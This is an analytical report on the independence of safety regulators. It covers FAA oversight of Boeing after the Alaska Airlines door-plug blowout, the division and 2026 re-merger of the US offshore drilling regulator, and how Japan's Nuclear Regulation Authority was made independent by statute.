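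On September 1, 2023, Boeing workers at the factory in Renton, Washington, reported five damaged rivets next to the plug. A contract mechanic working for Spirit AeroSystems, the fuselage supplier, recorded that he had replaced them, but Boeing's quality staff found that they were "just painted over". On September 18 someone opened the plug so that Spirit could do the repair properly, and the next day someone closed it without the bolts. The NTSB never established who opened or closed it. The door team's most experienced member, who usually opened plugs, was on leave, and nobody from the team was on duty when the plug was closed.

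Boeing's rules required a removal record whenever a worker disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted. The record would have prompted a new inspection after workers closed the door plug. Nobody created one, so the closed plug went uninspected, and insulation and interior panels then hid the empty bolt holes.

Both Boeing and the FAA knew that workers had trouble with this procedure. The instructions were more than 50 pages long and gave more space to exceptions than to cases that required a record. Boeing substantially revised them 11 times between 2013 and 2023. From 2018 to 2023, the procedure featured in 16 compliance cases, nine disclosed by Boeing and seven raised by the FAA. The agency accepted Boeing's corrective actions, but the problems continued.

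The FAA did not piece this history together through its audits. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which specifically mentioned the removal procedure. Managers planned the audits with a tool that placed all three of Boeing's main production sites in the highest risk category. The sites' size and dependence on suppliers guaranteed that rating, so it did not help inspectors decide where to look within a factory. The inspectors the NTSB interviewed did not know how the tool identified risks. The FAA also normally destroyed enforcement records after five years, which made a decade-long problem harder to see.

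The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* gives the probable cause as Boeing's failure to adequately train, guide and oversee its factory workers. It lists the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing factor. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in the agency's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that the same deficiencies could have led to other manufacturing errors and perhaps other accidents. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing* reports that she had many questions about "where the FAA was during all of this".

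Michael Whitaker, then the FAA's administrator, conceded to senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off and had focused too much on auditing paperwork. Boeing has changed how it builds the 737. An aircraft can now move to the next position on the line only if workers have reached set milestones or managers have assessed the risk and have a plan to deal with it. New members of the door team must perform each task ten times under supervision. The company has also developed a plug that prevents workers from fitting the interior panels unless extra locking devices are engaged.

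Some evidence favours Boeing. Airlines inspected nearly all of the 171 MAX 9s that the FAA grounded after the accident and found the bolts in place on every aircraft they inspected. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025) reports that the NTSB credited both Boeing and the FAA with improving their training and processes since the accident. The board's officials still wanted both to get better at identifying manufacturing risks.

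The NTSB could not determine whether pressure on the production line had contributed. It had planned to survey Boeing's workers in October 2024, but a strike began about two weeks earlier and lasted seven weeks. The board then dropped the survey because the answers would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023. Instead, it recommended that the FAA convene an independent panel to review the company's safety culture. When the FAA later announced that it was returning certificate authority to Boeing, it mentioned only that its own inspectors would observe that culture.

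### Checking a factory and checking a design

The accident is weak evidence against the Act's main reforms, which concerned the approval of designs. Boeing's design for the plug included the four bolts, and the error was in building the aircraft without them. Even if a manufacturer disclosed every dangerous failure of a door plug and a fully independent engineer approved the design, a worker could still leave out the bolts.

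The Act did address factories by requiring safety management systems, but too late for this aircraft. The FAA did not issue the final rule until April 2024, and Boeing has until 2027 to comply. Boeing had run a voluntary system since 2021, which the FAA had accepted but did not audit. The inspectors interviewed had received no training in overseeing such systems. The NTSB asked 15 production staff and managers what a safety management system was, and none could explain it.

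Delegation of the airworthiness certificate was not to blame either, because the FAA had withdrawn Boeing's authority to issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019. The agency itself was responsible for certifying the Alaska Airlines aircraft before Boeing delivered it, about three months before the accident. By then the interior panels covered the empty bolt holes, so FAA certification offered no protection against this kind of fault. To catch it, the FAA would have needed an inspector present during the repair or a reliable record that the repair had happened.

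### What the FAA withdrew and returned

The FAA restricted Boeing several times after 2018, always in response to a crash, an accident or a known quality problem. It began to relax the restrictions in 2025.

| Date | FAA decision | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Takes over airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX | Two fatal crashes |
| 2022 | Takes over airworthiness certificates for the 787 | Production quality problems |
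| May 2022 | Renews Boeing's ODA for three years | Boeing had wanted five |
| January 2024 | Grounds 171 MAX 9s and caps MAX production at 38 a month | Door-plug accident |
| May 2025 | Renews the ODA for three more years | Renewal takes effect on June 1 |
| September 2025 | Lets Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks | Review of production quality |
| From October 2025 | Raises the production cap to 42 a month, and later to 47 | Boeing wants to build more aircraft |
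| July 2026 | Restores Boeing's authority over certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft | Results of the alternating weeks |

The production cap is the best evidence that the FAA had become willing to refuse Boeing something valuable. Airlines pay most of an aircraft's price on delivery, so a limit on output directly restricts Boeing's income. The FAA kept the cap at 38 aircraft a month for 21 months, but it cannot have constrained Boeing for that whole period, because the strike effectively stopped production for seven weeks in autumn 2024.

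After the accident, the FAA also required Boeing to produce a plan for improving safety and quality, and senior officials met the company weekly to review its progress. Boeing selected six measures for the plan, which the FAA helped it refine:

- the share of employees who are proficient at their jobs;
- rework caused by faulty parts that reach final assembly;
- shortages of parts;
- total hours of rework per aircraft;
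- unfinished jobs when an aircraft leaves the factory;
- the average number of errors that slip through per job.

These measures are relevant to the door-plug accident, which began with a repair that workers had postponed while the aircraft moved down the line. However, Boeing collects the data, so the FAA still relies partly on the company's evidence about itself, although it can compare that evidence with its own inspections.

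The ODA renewals are a less convincing sign of control. In 2022 the FAA granted Boeing three years instead of the five it wanted, which brought the next review forward. But the FAA granted another three years in May 2025, a month before the NTSB adopted its findings on the accident. Refusing to renew would have stopped much of Boeing's certification work, because the FAA does not have the staff to take it over. Boeing knows this, so a threat to end the whole authorization is not very credible. The FAA has more influence when it takes back a single task or limits production, because it can keep those restrictions in place for years.

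### What the alternating weeks can show

Boeing and the FAA began issuing airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks on September 29, 2025. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to observe critical stages of assembly, look for trends and check whether employees could report problems without fear. The FAA (2026) then returned full authority to Boeing from July 20, 2026. Its main evidence was that it had seen "comparable production quality findings" over eight months, whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates.

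Having Boeing and the FAA check aircraft in alternating weeks was a sensible way to test Boeing's unit. Both checked aircraft from the same production lines over the same months, so any general improvement in quality would have affected both sets of results. If Boeing's staff had been lenient, they would probably have recorded fewer problems than the FAA's inspectors.

But the FAA's announcement does not define "comparable" or include the figures needed to judge the result: how many aircraft each side checked, how many faults there were, and how serious they were. Boeing's staff also had good reason to be careful, because they knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own and that the company wanted its full authority back. The trial may therefore be a poor guide to how they will act in a few years, when a delivery is late and nobody is comparing their work.

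The trial was also too small to reveal much about rare faults. Suppose Boeing built 737s at a rate of 40 a month and its own staff certified half of them, or 160 aircraft in eight months. Even if none had a serious fault, the true rate could be almost 2%, by the common statistical rule that the upper limit at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of cases. The missing bolts affected one of the 171 aircraft that the FAA grounded. At that rate, there is about a 40% chance that a sample of 160 would contain no such fault. If it did contain one, both Boeing and the FAA might miss it, because they were checking finished aircraft. Comparable findings could therefore mean that both did the job well or that both overlooked the same things.

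A better argument for restoring Boeing's authority is that it saves inspectors' time. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's current administrator, said that inspectors would now spend more time identifying risks earlier in manufacturing. The door-plug accident supports his argument, since the FAA had issued the 737 MAX's certificates itself for years and doing so did not reveal the missing bolts. But the benefit depends on inspectors moving to the assembly line. The FAA promised to continue its inspections and audits there without committing to a number of inspectors or hours.

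### Certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10

The two new 737 models are a better test of the Act's reforms to design approval. Before certifying the MAX 7 in August 2026, the FAA required a redesigned engine anti-ice system because the old one could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. Boeing's *FAA certifies 737-7* (2026) describes several years of testing and safety assessment under FAA oversight. In it, Stephanie Pope, head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told employees that the approval validated the rigour of their design. The changes the FAA required suggest that the design also benefited from outside scrutiny.

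The FAA certified the MAX 10 on October 20, 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, calls it the first commercial aircraft approved under the full requirements of the 2020 Act. That claim needs some qualification, because Congress granted an exemption on crew alerting and required improvements in return. The approval set the dates for those improvements at October 2027 for newly built 737s and October 2029 for existing MAX aircraft.

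Boeing had a strong commercial interest in this approval because it had 1,555 orders for the MAX 10, more than 30% of its outstanding MAX orders. In July 2026 Boeing reported that the model's system safety assessments were only 32% complete. The FAA approved the aircraft about three months later. Airways points out that the percentage was Boeing's own measure of progress and did not show how much the FAA had approved. Much of the remaining work may have been close to finished. Without knowing when the FAA received each assessment and what it questioned, an outsider cannot tell whether its engineers had enough time.

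Shortly before the approval, the FAA also decided that a software problem affecting automated navigation during some missed approaches, when a pilot abandons a landing, was not a safety concern. The decision may well have been correct, but it also removed an obstacle to certification when delay would have been expensive for Boeing. The technical reasoning therefore matters more than the fact that the FAA reviewed the problem.

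### Whether the FAA has enough people

The FAA's plans for closer factory oversight depend on having enough inspectors. When the Alaska Airlines aircraft was in production, the agency had 23 inspectors and 11 engineers overseeing Boeing's manufacturing, but only five of the inspectors worked on the 737. After the accident, according to the NTSB, the FAA began hiring more than 15 additional inspectors for Boeing and its suppliers. Experience is harder to replace than staff numbers, however, and the expert panel found in the report published by the FAA that experienced people were leaving both Boeing's unit and the FAA teams that supervised it.

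More recent evidence covers the FAA as a whole. In *Federal Aviation Administration*, Collins (2025), a director at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told a House committee that the FAA had yet to fully carry out three recommendations on gaps in its employees' skills and training. In *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, Behm (2026), the department's deputy inspector general, reported that a shortage of inspectors made it difficult for the FAA to complete all its required inspections. For example, 33% of inspector posts were vacant at the office overseeing United Airlines. The FAA sometimes remotely carried out inspections that would usually need someone on site.

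Behm was discussing airline maintenance, and neither he nor Collins gave staffing figures for the office that oversees Boeing, so their testimony doesn't prove that Boeing's factories have too few inspectors. However, Behm also found that inspectors did not consistently use past records to identify recurring violations at airlines. A very similar failure occurred with Boeing's removal procedure, which suggests that the weakness extends beyond one office.

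The FAA is still repairing its system for auditing Boeing. In October 2024, after a two-year audit, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported problems similar to those the NTSB found, including the FAA's difficulty in spotting repeated faults in Boeing's production. The FAA gave target dates for its remedies from September 2025 to March 2028. It returned full certificate authority to Boeing about 20 months before the last of those dates.

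### Pressure for faster certification

Congress may change the system again. The Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, a 2026 bill, addresses how long the FAA takes to certify aircraft and how much of the work it delegates. Manufacturers reasonably complain about delays, since the FAA itself said its review of the MAX 7 took almost a decade. But Boeing needed some of that time to solve technical problems, including one with the anti-ice system, and a deadline for the FAA would not have solved them sooner.

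Deadlines could still help with routine decisions, especially if Congress also paid for more engineers. They would be riskier if the FAA had to justify keeping work for itself, as it did under the "delegate fully" clause of 2018. If the FAA also had too few engineers, the easiest way to meet its deadlines could be to hand more of the checking back to Boeing.

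## Did splitting the US offshore regulator separate safety from leasing?

The split separated safety from leasing formally, but much less in daily work, and it lasted less than 15 years. In 2010 and 2011 the Interior Department divided the Minerals Management Service (MMS) into a revenue office, a leasing bureau and a safety bureau. The leasing and safety bureaus answered to the same assistant secretary and shared offices and computer systems, and no statute required Interior to keep them apart. In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged them again with a four-page order. The tougher drilling rules that regulators wrote after the Deepwater Horizon disaster did not depend on the split, and Interior kept them when it merged the bureaus.

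### How Interior divided the agency

Ken Salazar, the Interior secretary under President Obama, ordered the split in May 2010, a month after the Macondo well blew out. Revenue collection was the easiest function to separate. On October 1, 2010, the MMS staff who collected royalties moved to a new Office of Natural Resources Revenue (ONRR), according to a history by the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. The office reported to Interior's assistant secretary for policy, management and budget, who did not run the leasing programme.

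Separating leasing from safety took a year longer. In the meantime, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement handled both. On October 1, 2011, Interior replaced it with two bureaus. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) leased the seabed, estimated how much oil and gas it held and reviewed the environmental effects of drilling. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) issued drilling permits, inspected rigs and enforced the rules. An oil company now bought its lease from BOEM and submitted its exploration plan there, then applied to BSEE for a drilling permit.

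The delay reflected how closely leasing and safety work were connected. For example, the leasing staff used studies of where the oil lay to decide what to offer, and the safety staff used them to check how companies developed a discovery. According to Carrigan, a task force counted 49 points at which the new bureaus would depend on each other.

The safety and leasing directors both reported to the assistant secretary for land and minerals management. In *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management*, the order that split the regulator, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar promised "independent safety and environmental oversight". But if the safety director wanted to hold up a project that the leasing director supported, the dispute would go to the assistant secretary, who oversaw them both. Neither director had a fixed term.

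### What the presidential commission had wanted

In January 2011, nine months before the two bureaus opened, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill called Salazar's plan a significant improvement but warned that safety staff would still not be fully insulated from pressure to raise production and lease revenue. It recommended an independent agency within Interior with its own enforcement powers. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said the split was "not enough", according to KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched* (2011). He suggested giving the head of safety a set term to protect against changes in the political mood.

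In *Discussion Draft Legislation to Reorganize the Interior Department's Offshore Energy Agencies*, Boesch (2011), one of the commissioners, described the commission's proposed safety agency to a House subcommittee. The president would appoint a qualified executive to lead it for five or six years, subject to Senate confirmation, so the head of safety would often serve into the next administration. The agency would report directly to the secretary, bypassing the assistant secretary who supervised leasing. Some people had urged the commission to move safety out of Interior altogether, but it decided that a separate reporting line to the secretary would be enough.

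| | Before May 2010 | From October 2011 | Commission's proposal | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | MMS | ONRR, under the assistant secretary for policy, management and budget | Separate from safety | ONRR, unchanged |
| Leasing | MMS | BOEM, under the assistant secretary for land and minerals | Separate from safety | Marine Minerals Administration, under the assistant secretary for land and minerals |
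| Safety | MMS | BSEE, under the assistant secretary for land and minerals | Independent agency reporting to the secretary | Marine Minerals Administration, under the assistant secretary for land and minerals |
| Term of the safety head | Not fixed | Not fixed | Five to six years | Not fixed |

The commission also wanted the industry to pay for its own regulation. Boesch told the subcommittee that inspection fees covered only about 3% of the interim agency's budget. He estimated that a charge of a few cents per barrel of oil could cover the essential work, including environmental assessments. Fees would have made the regulator less dependent on the annual budget, though Congress could still have cut them.

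The former commissioners continued to monitor the reforms through Oil Spill Commission Action (OSCA). OSCA (2012) noted that the new bureaus were not completely independent, but said Interior had strong budgetary and operational reasons for the arrangement. The former commissioners were more critical of Congress. The House passed a bill in July 2010 to put separate bureaus into law, but it was never enacted. A Republican draft the following year would also have put the division into law, though Boesch objected that it left safety and leasing under one assistant secretary. Congress had still not acted by June 2013. Boesch (2013) told a House committee that Congress's lack of response had largely been a disappointment, and that many of the management and safety improvements belonged in law.

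### The new drilling rules

New rules, rather than the division of the MMS itself, required oil companies to operate differently. The first important ones came out in October 2010, when the interim agency still handled both leasing and safety.

The Drilling Safety Rule set stricter requirements for keeping a well sealed during drilling. It required more testing of blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that can shut a well in an emergency. Professional engineers and independent experts also had to check well designs and control equipment. The Workplace Safety Rule required every company to have a safety management system by November 2011. A 2013 addition to that rule gave every worker the power to stop dangerous work and required accredited outside auditors to check the systems.

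The MMS had discussed safety management with the American Petroleum Institute since the early 1990s and had begun preparing a rule in 2006, but the commission found that industry opposition had kept the agency from adopting one. The interim agency issued the rule within six months of the blowout, before its leasing and safety staff were separated. The disaster had changed the politics enough to get the rule adopted despite the agency's conflicting mandates.

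Industry kept a large role under the new rules. The Workplace Safety Rule made the institute's recommended practice a legal requirement. The institute, which was the industry's main lobby, also opened a Center for Offshore Safety, which began certifying the auditors who would check companies' systems. The center was partly a response to the commission's call for the industry to police itself better. But the regulator now relied on auditors whom the oil companies hired and the institute's center certified. This was closer to delegated certification than anything in the old system, although the auditors came from outside the companies and did not make findings on the government's behalf.

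The commission had wanted a bigger change in how companies prove they can drill safely. Under the "safety case" approach used in the North Sea, the operator and the rig's owner assess the risks of a particular operation and draw up a plan to manage them, covering every contractor involved. The company has to show that the operation is safe, whereas under a purely prescriptive system an inspector has to find a broken rule. The commission proposed starting with the Arctic, areas of complex geology and wells in more than 5,000 feet of water. Interior's safety management rule borrowed part of this idea but did not require companies to get a full safety case approved before drilling.

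BSEE issued the most important rule of its own, on well control, in April 2016. It set minimum standards for the design, testing and repair of blowout preventers and required companies to monitor riskier wells in real time. Companies also had to have critical equipment verified by organisations the bureau had approved. In May 2019, under President Trump, the bureau kept most of these provisions but stopped approving the verifiers, so companies chose independent third parties themselves. In August 2023, under President Biden, it tightened the rule again. A blowout preventer now had to be able to seal the well at all times, up to the limits of the well's design. Companies had to begin investigating an equipment failure within 90 days, down from 120, and could no longer send their failure data to a third party instead of the bureau.

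Some of the 2019 changes may have been reasonable, since engineers can disagree about how much detail a rule needs. But separation from the leasing bureau did not protect BSEE from the White House. BSEE was separate throughout this period, yet it loosened the rule under one president and tightened it under the next.

### What the safety bureau achieved

The most costly refusal of this period came before BSEE existed. In May 2010 Interior suspended new deep-water drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the suspension as too broad, but Interior quickly issued another with much the same effect. It lifted that one in October 2010 but didn't approve the first new deep-water well until the end of February 2011. The industry and the Gulf states pressed hard for an earlier restart. But President Obama had asked for the suspension, so it is poor evidence that a safety regulator would defy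 its own government.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the new bureaus in July 2012, nine months after they opened. According to Carrigan's summary, it found them using the same computer system and the same New Orleans office as before. Interior officials expected no significant change in how the staff worked. One senior official told the auditors that the split would not "put up a wall" and that colleagues could still walk down the hall to settle a problem. This was partly deliberate, because Interior wanted to keep the benefits of coordination. It also left the leasing staff as close to the safety staff as they had been before the spill.

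Later GAO audits found problems at BSEE that had little to do with the leasing bureau and that separating the two could not solve. In February 2016, GAO reported that BSEE's internal restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations, environmental compliance work and enforcement. Its investigators were still using policies that predated Deepwater Horizon. In a 2017 audit, GAO called for stronger commitment from the bureau's leaders.

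Funding and staffing increased at first. Congress approved $29 million in emergency funds soon after the blowout, and the Obama administration then asked for another $91 million, including $25 million from higher inspection fees. Staffing later fell, from 1,500 full-time employees across the two bureaus under President Biden to about 1,000 in 2026, as Northey and Stevenson report in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (2026).

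BSEE still inspected offshore structures often. Interior counted about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, when it oversaw nearly 1,300 offshore structures, an average of roughly nine each. The total doesn't show how thorough the inspections were, what problems they found or whether companies corrected them.

Accident figures are not much more help. The commission found that US offshore drilling had the highest reported death rate among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate, and it suspected that companies were failing to report many injuries. A fall in reported injuries could therefore mean safer work or less reporting. The commission also wanted companies to report near misses, and wanted the results made public, because near misses can warn of a serious accident.

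The absence of another blowout on the scale of Macondo is also weak evidence that BSEE did better than the MMS. Offshore oil operations in US federal waters spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years to 2009, according to Carrigan. Anyone who judged the MMS by spills at the end of 2009 would have thought it a success. The Macondo well then released more than 40 times as much oil in three months.

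### Did the combined agency cause the failure?

Carrigan, a public policy professor at George Washington University, argues that the MMS did not fail simply because it had conflicting duties. His case is strongest on revenue collection. Interior created the MMS in 1982 largely because the scientific agency that had been collecting royalties neglected the job. Interior therefore put the collectors in their own division in Colorado, staffed mainly with tax and business professionals and far from the engineers and inspectors near the Gulf. The two groups shared so little information that the MMS struggled to check what companies owed. The collectors are unlikely to have had much influence on how inspectors did their work. When Interior turned the division into ONRR, it largely formalised a separation that already existed.

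Leasing and safety staff did work closely together. A GW Regulatory Studies Center review of Carrigan's 2017 book *Structured to Fail?* explains that he saw a greater danger here that the agency would neglect safety to promote drilling. But he traces the neglect to political and public pressure for more oil and gas. MMS staff testified at 41 non-budget congressional hearings between 1996 and 2009, and only one dealt substantially with regulation. In the previous 14 years, 22 of 77 had. The GAO also focused more on revenue, publishing 34 reports on the agency's revenue collection and seven on its management of offshore energy from 1986 to 2009.

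Carrigan adds that dividing an agency creates problems of its own. Before 1982, two Interior agencies shared the offshore programme, and a House committee complained of neglect, duplication and turf wars. In the years before the spill, members of Congress were still proposing to bring more oil and gas functions together, and none of their plans would have broken up the MMS. Carrigan considers the eventual split largely symbolic but sees an advantage in how little it changed, because it did not commit the government to a structure that the public might reject once anger over the spill had faded.

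The public quickly loses interest in rare disasters, as Carrigan's own figures on hearings and news coverage show, so a safety reform that lasts only as long as that interest will probably be gone before the next disaster.

Carrigan's account also suggests that a real separation of safety from leasing might have weakened the political pressure, even if it could not have removed it. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, he found that the pressure worked largely because the MMS had tied its safety staff so closely to the staff who leased the seabed. His statistics suggest that mixed duties are a problem more generally. Using White House ratings of more than 1,000 federal programmes, he found that regulators with other duties scored on average 32% lower than those without, according to the Cato Institute's *Structured to Fail*, another review of the book. The ratings are limited evidence,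 because the executive branch was grading itself on whether programmes met their goals, and a programme can meet its goals without making anyone safer. Carrigan also does not think that conflicting goals explain the whole difference.

The commission was much more certain. It concluded that mixing these duties had "led inevitably to internal tensions and a confusion of goals" and had left the MMS more open to outside pressure. It reached this conclusion knowing that the revenue staff had their own division. Its evidence was that the industry had repeatedly used political allies to shorten the agency's reviews of drilling plans and to delay or weaken its safety management rule. This fits Carrigan's emphasis on politics fairly well, and the two disagree mainly over how much a different structure could have helped.

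Some evidence that the split helped comes from Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years and retired in 2025. He told Northey and Stevenson that safety used to come up with Interior's leaders mainly after an accident. Once BSEE existed, its director automatically attended their regular meetings with bureau heads. The GAO's 2012 findings about shared corridors and computers would not have reflected this change, because it happened at the top of the department. But Cruickshank thought a combined agency could give safety the same prominence if its managers wanted to.

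### The merger of July 2026

The idea of reuniting the bureaus had circulated since 2011, and President Trump's first Interior secretary, Ryan Zinke, considered it publicly in 2017. The Department of the Interior (2026) announced the plan on April 3, 2026. On July 10, Burgum signed Order 3451, published as the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*. The order took effect immediately and transferred all the staff, powers and duties of BOEM and BSEE to a new Marine Minerals Administration.

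Interior defended the merger mainly on grounds of efficiency. The two bureaus had separate executives, administrative staff and information systems, although their regional operations already shared locations in New Orleans, Alaska and California. A single agency, the department argued, could deploy its experts more flexibly and consider safety at every stage, from leasing to the removal of old platforms. Interior also wanted to advance the administration's "energy dominance and critical minerals priorities". The combined agency fails the mandate test because the people who decide whether drilling is safe now work for a director who is also expected to expand drilling.

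Burgum left two parts of the 2010 reforms in place. ONRR still collects the revenue separately, which Interior said would avoid future conflicts of interest. The safety rules also remained in force, including those on well control, blowout preventers, safety management and third-party verification. In a post on an offshore energy blog, *Secretarial order establishing the Marine Minerals Administration*, Bud (2026) praised the order and called the separate revenue office prudent. Matthew Giacona, the new agency's acting director, replied that experienced civil servants had played a leading role in the reunification.

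If Carrigan is right, however, Interior kept the separation that mattered least to safety and ended a more important one. The department defended this choice by arguing that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed companies' operational failures, not the organisation of the MMS. That is true of the immediate causes, but the commission also called for fundamental reform of the regulator's structure and criticised Salazar's plan for not separating safety from leasing enough.

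Critics of the merger drew on the commission's findings. The environmental group NRDC, in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, predicted a return to regulatory capture. It also accused the administration of already gutting protections such as the well control rule. The Department of the Interior, in *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks". Juliette Kayyem, who helped lead the federal response to the 2010 spill, told Northey and Stevenson that licensing starts to overwhelm safety when one agency does both. She also said efficiency should not be the goal, because safety regulation is supposed to slow dangerous projects down.

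The oil industry does not seem to have demanded the merger. James Noe, a lawyer who lobbies for offshore companies, said the industry had not considered the original split necessary but had not strongly objected to it. He attributed the merger to the government's wish to organise the first seabed mining in US waters. Noe has an interest in playing down his clients' influence, but seabed mining companies had openly asked for faster permits and clearer lines of authority.

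### Fewer staff and more work

The proposed cuts may affect safety more than the merger itself. For fiscal 2027, the administration asked Congress to reduce the agency's staff by about 20%, to 874 people, and its funding by 42%. That would leave it with about 42% fewer employees than the two bureaus had under President Biden. The proposal would also cut oil spill research by 37%. A House spending bill proposed smaller cuts of 20% for BOEM and 11% for BSEE, according to the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026).

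Meanwhile, the work is growing because a 2025 budget law requires many more sales of oil and gas leases, including five more off Alaska by 2032, after a sale there earlier in 2026. Regulators had held only five sales there in the previous 20 years. In autumn 2025 BSEE's top official in Alaska wrote in a public comment that cuts had left his office "below sustainable levels" even for the existing leases. The administration put him on leave after the press reported the comment. Whatever the administration's reasons, other safety staff would have good cause to think they could lose their jobs for a public warning.

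Burgum told a congressional hearing in May that he wanted "more inspectors". He pointed out that Interior had moved communications, technology and personnel staff into his office, so part of the decline in the bureaus' staffing may reflect transfers rather than lost expertise. Interior could also reassign people who had worked on offshore wind, which the administration opposes. Cruickshank added that extra lease sales create little work unless companies buy the leases and start projects. These are fair points about total headcount, but they don't address the Alaska official's complaint that his office was short of people for work it already had.

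Two days before Burgum signed the order, four Democratic members of Congress asked the GAO to review the merger. In a letter published by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee (2026), they asked whether Interior had set measurable objectives for the new agency, planned the transition properly and secured enough staff and scientific expertise. They also asked how the agency would protect its decisions from undue influence and consult states and tribes. The GAO confirmed in July that it had received the request and was considering whether and when to conduct the review.

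### Why one order could undo another

Salazar and Burgum relied on the same legal authority, a 1950 reorganisation plan that lets the Interior secretary decide which officials and offices carry out the department's functions. James Watt, President Reagan's Interior secretary, had also created the MMS by order in 1982. Three secretaries therefore combined, divided and recombined the offshore regulator without a new law. Congress could have prevented the recombination by passing a statute that required a separate safety agency, as the 2010 House bill would have done.

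Congress still controls the department's funding. At a hearing in April, Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that funds Interior, told Burgum that a 2026 budget law required the department to notify Congress and get its approval before shifting funds between programmes. Merkley had learned of the merger from the news, as Stevenson reports in *Burgum gets heat over offshore agency reorganization* (2026). Burgum still went ahead with the merger in July. A spending restriction can delay or complicate a reorganisation, but it is a weaker safeguard than a law that specifies who must run the safety agency and to whom its head reports.

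The next secretary could divide the agency again just as easily, but rebuilding its expertise would take much longer, particularly if experienced inspectors and engineers had left.

### The first months of the merged agency

Within a week of the order, the new agency published a proposed notice for the country's first offshore sale of critical mineral leases, as Schuler reports in *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale* (2026). In November it completed its first sale of a seabed mining area on the US continental shelf, at 20 cents an acre, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre* (2026).

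On August 3, Interior also proposed to relax a 2016 rule on Arctic drilling. The changes would affect the real-time monitoring of blowout preventers and the review of spill response plans, and would remove one planning requirement, as Anchondo explains in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (2026). Giacona said that the proposal would preserve safeguards for workers and the environment. The merger cannot be the only cause of the proposal, since the first Trump administration had tried to loosen Arctic requirements while the bureaus were separate. But the proposal came less than a month after Interior had kept every existing rule in force, and it showed that keeping those rules gave little protection against later changes.

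Giacona did not stay to complete the merger. In late August, Patteson reported in *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (2026) that he would join the company at the start of September. Halliburton is one of the three companies whose mistakes the commission linked to the Macondo blowout. The move shows how closely the agency's leadership remained connected to the industry it regulates, but it is not evidence that Giacona favoured Halliburton while in office. Cruickshank had said he was well regarded within BOEM. Burgum's order gives the agency's director until April 2027 to settle who has authority over safety and environmental enforcement, and until July 2027 to report on improvements to inspections.

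## How was Japan's new nuclear regulator made independent?

Japan rebuilt its nuclear regulator by statute, so no minister can reverse the reform by order, the way Burgum reversed the offshore reform. The 2012 law that created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) gave safety decisions to five commissioners with fixed terms, whom the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. It also restricted staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. But much of the NRA's early power came from circumstances that the law did not create. Nearly all of Japan's reactors were shut down, and their owners needed the NRA's approval to restart them.

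### The diagnosis behind the law

Four bodies investigated the Fukushima accident, and each suspected the others of bias, according to *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of their reports. The parliamentary commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa described how regulators and operators had colluded. It found that TEPCO had used its close relationship with the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and worked through the power companies' federation to interfere in the regulators' decisions. The commission wanted a regulator independent of the operators, of politicians and of the parts of government that promoted nuclear power, according to the Cabinet Office's *FY2019 Summary of Countermeasures for the Accident*.

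The commission's report came too late to affect the law's wording. The government promulgated the law on June 27, 2012, and the commission reported on July 5, according to the Cabinet Office's 2026 report on its response to the commission. But the commission had held public hearings for months, and lawmakers had reached a similar conclusion. The law's first article refers to the problems that arise when one organisation both promotes and regulates nuclear power.

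The government had proposed an agency inside the environment ministry. Opposition parties insisted on an independent commission, and the Diet, Japan's parliament, agreed. It also told the government to review the arrangement within three years in light of Kurokawa's findings.

### Five commissioners

The NRA is formally attached to the Ministry of the Environment, but the minister cannot tell it what to decide. Under the Act, published in English by the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012), the chairman and four commissioners "shall exercise their authority independently". The NRA is an "Article 3" commission, named after a provision in the law on government organisation, which means it can make binding decisions in its own name. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was meant to double-check the old agency's work, could only advise. The NRA can also issue its own regulations, make safety recommendations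 to other ministries and ask them how they have responded.

The prime minister appoints the commissioners with the consent of both houses of the Diet. If the Diet is not sitting, the prime minister can fill a vacancy temporarily, but must dismiss the new commissioner if the houses later withhold consent. Commissioners serve for five years. The prime minister must dismiss any who become ineligible, for example by taking a job with a nuclear operator. Otherwise, the prime minister can dismiss a commissioner only for incapacity or misconduct, after hearing the NRA's views and with the consent of both houses.

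These protections are much stronger than those of the US offshore safety director, who had no fixed term. Their one obvious weakness is that commissioners can be reappointed, which gives those who want another term a reason to avoid angering the government as their current one ends.

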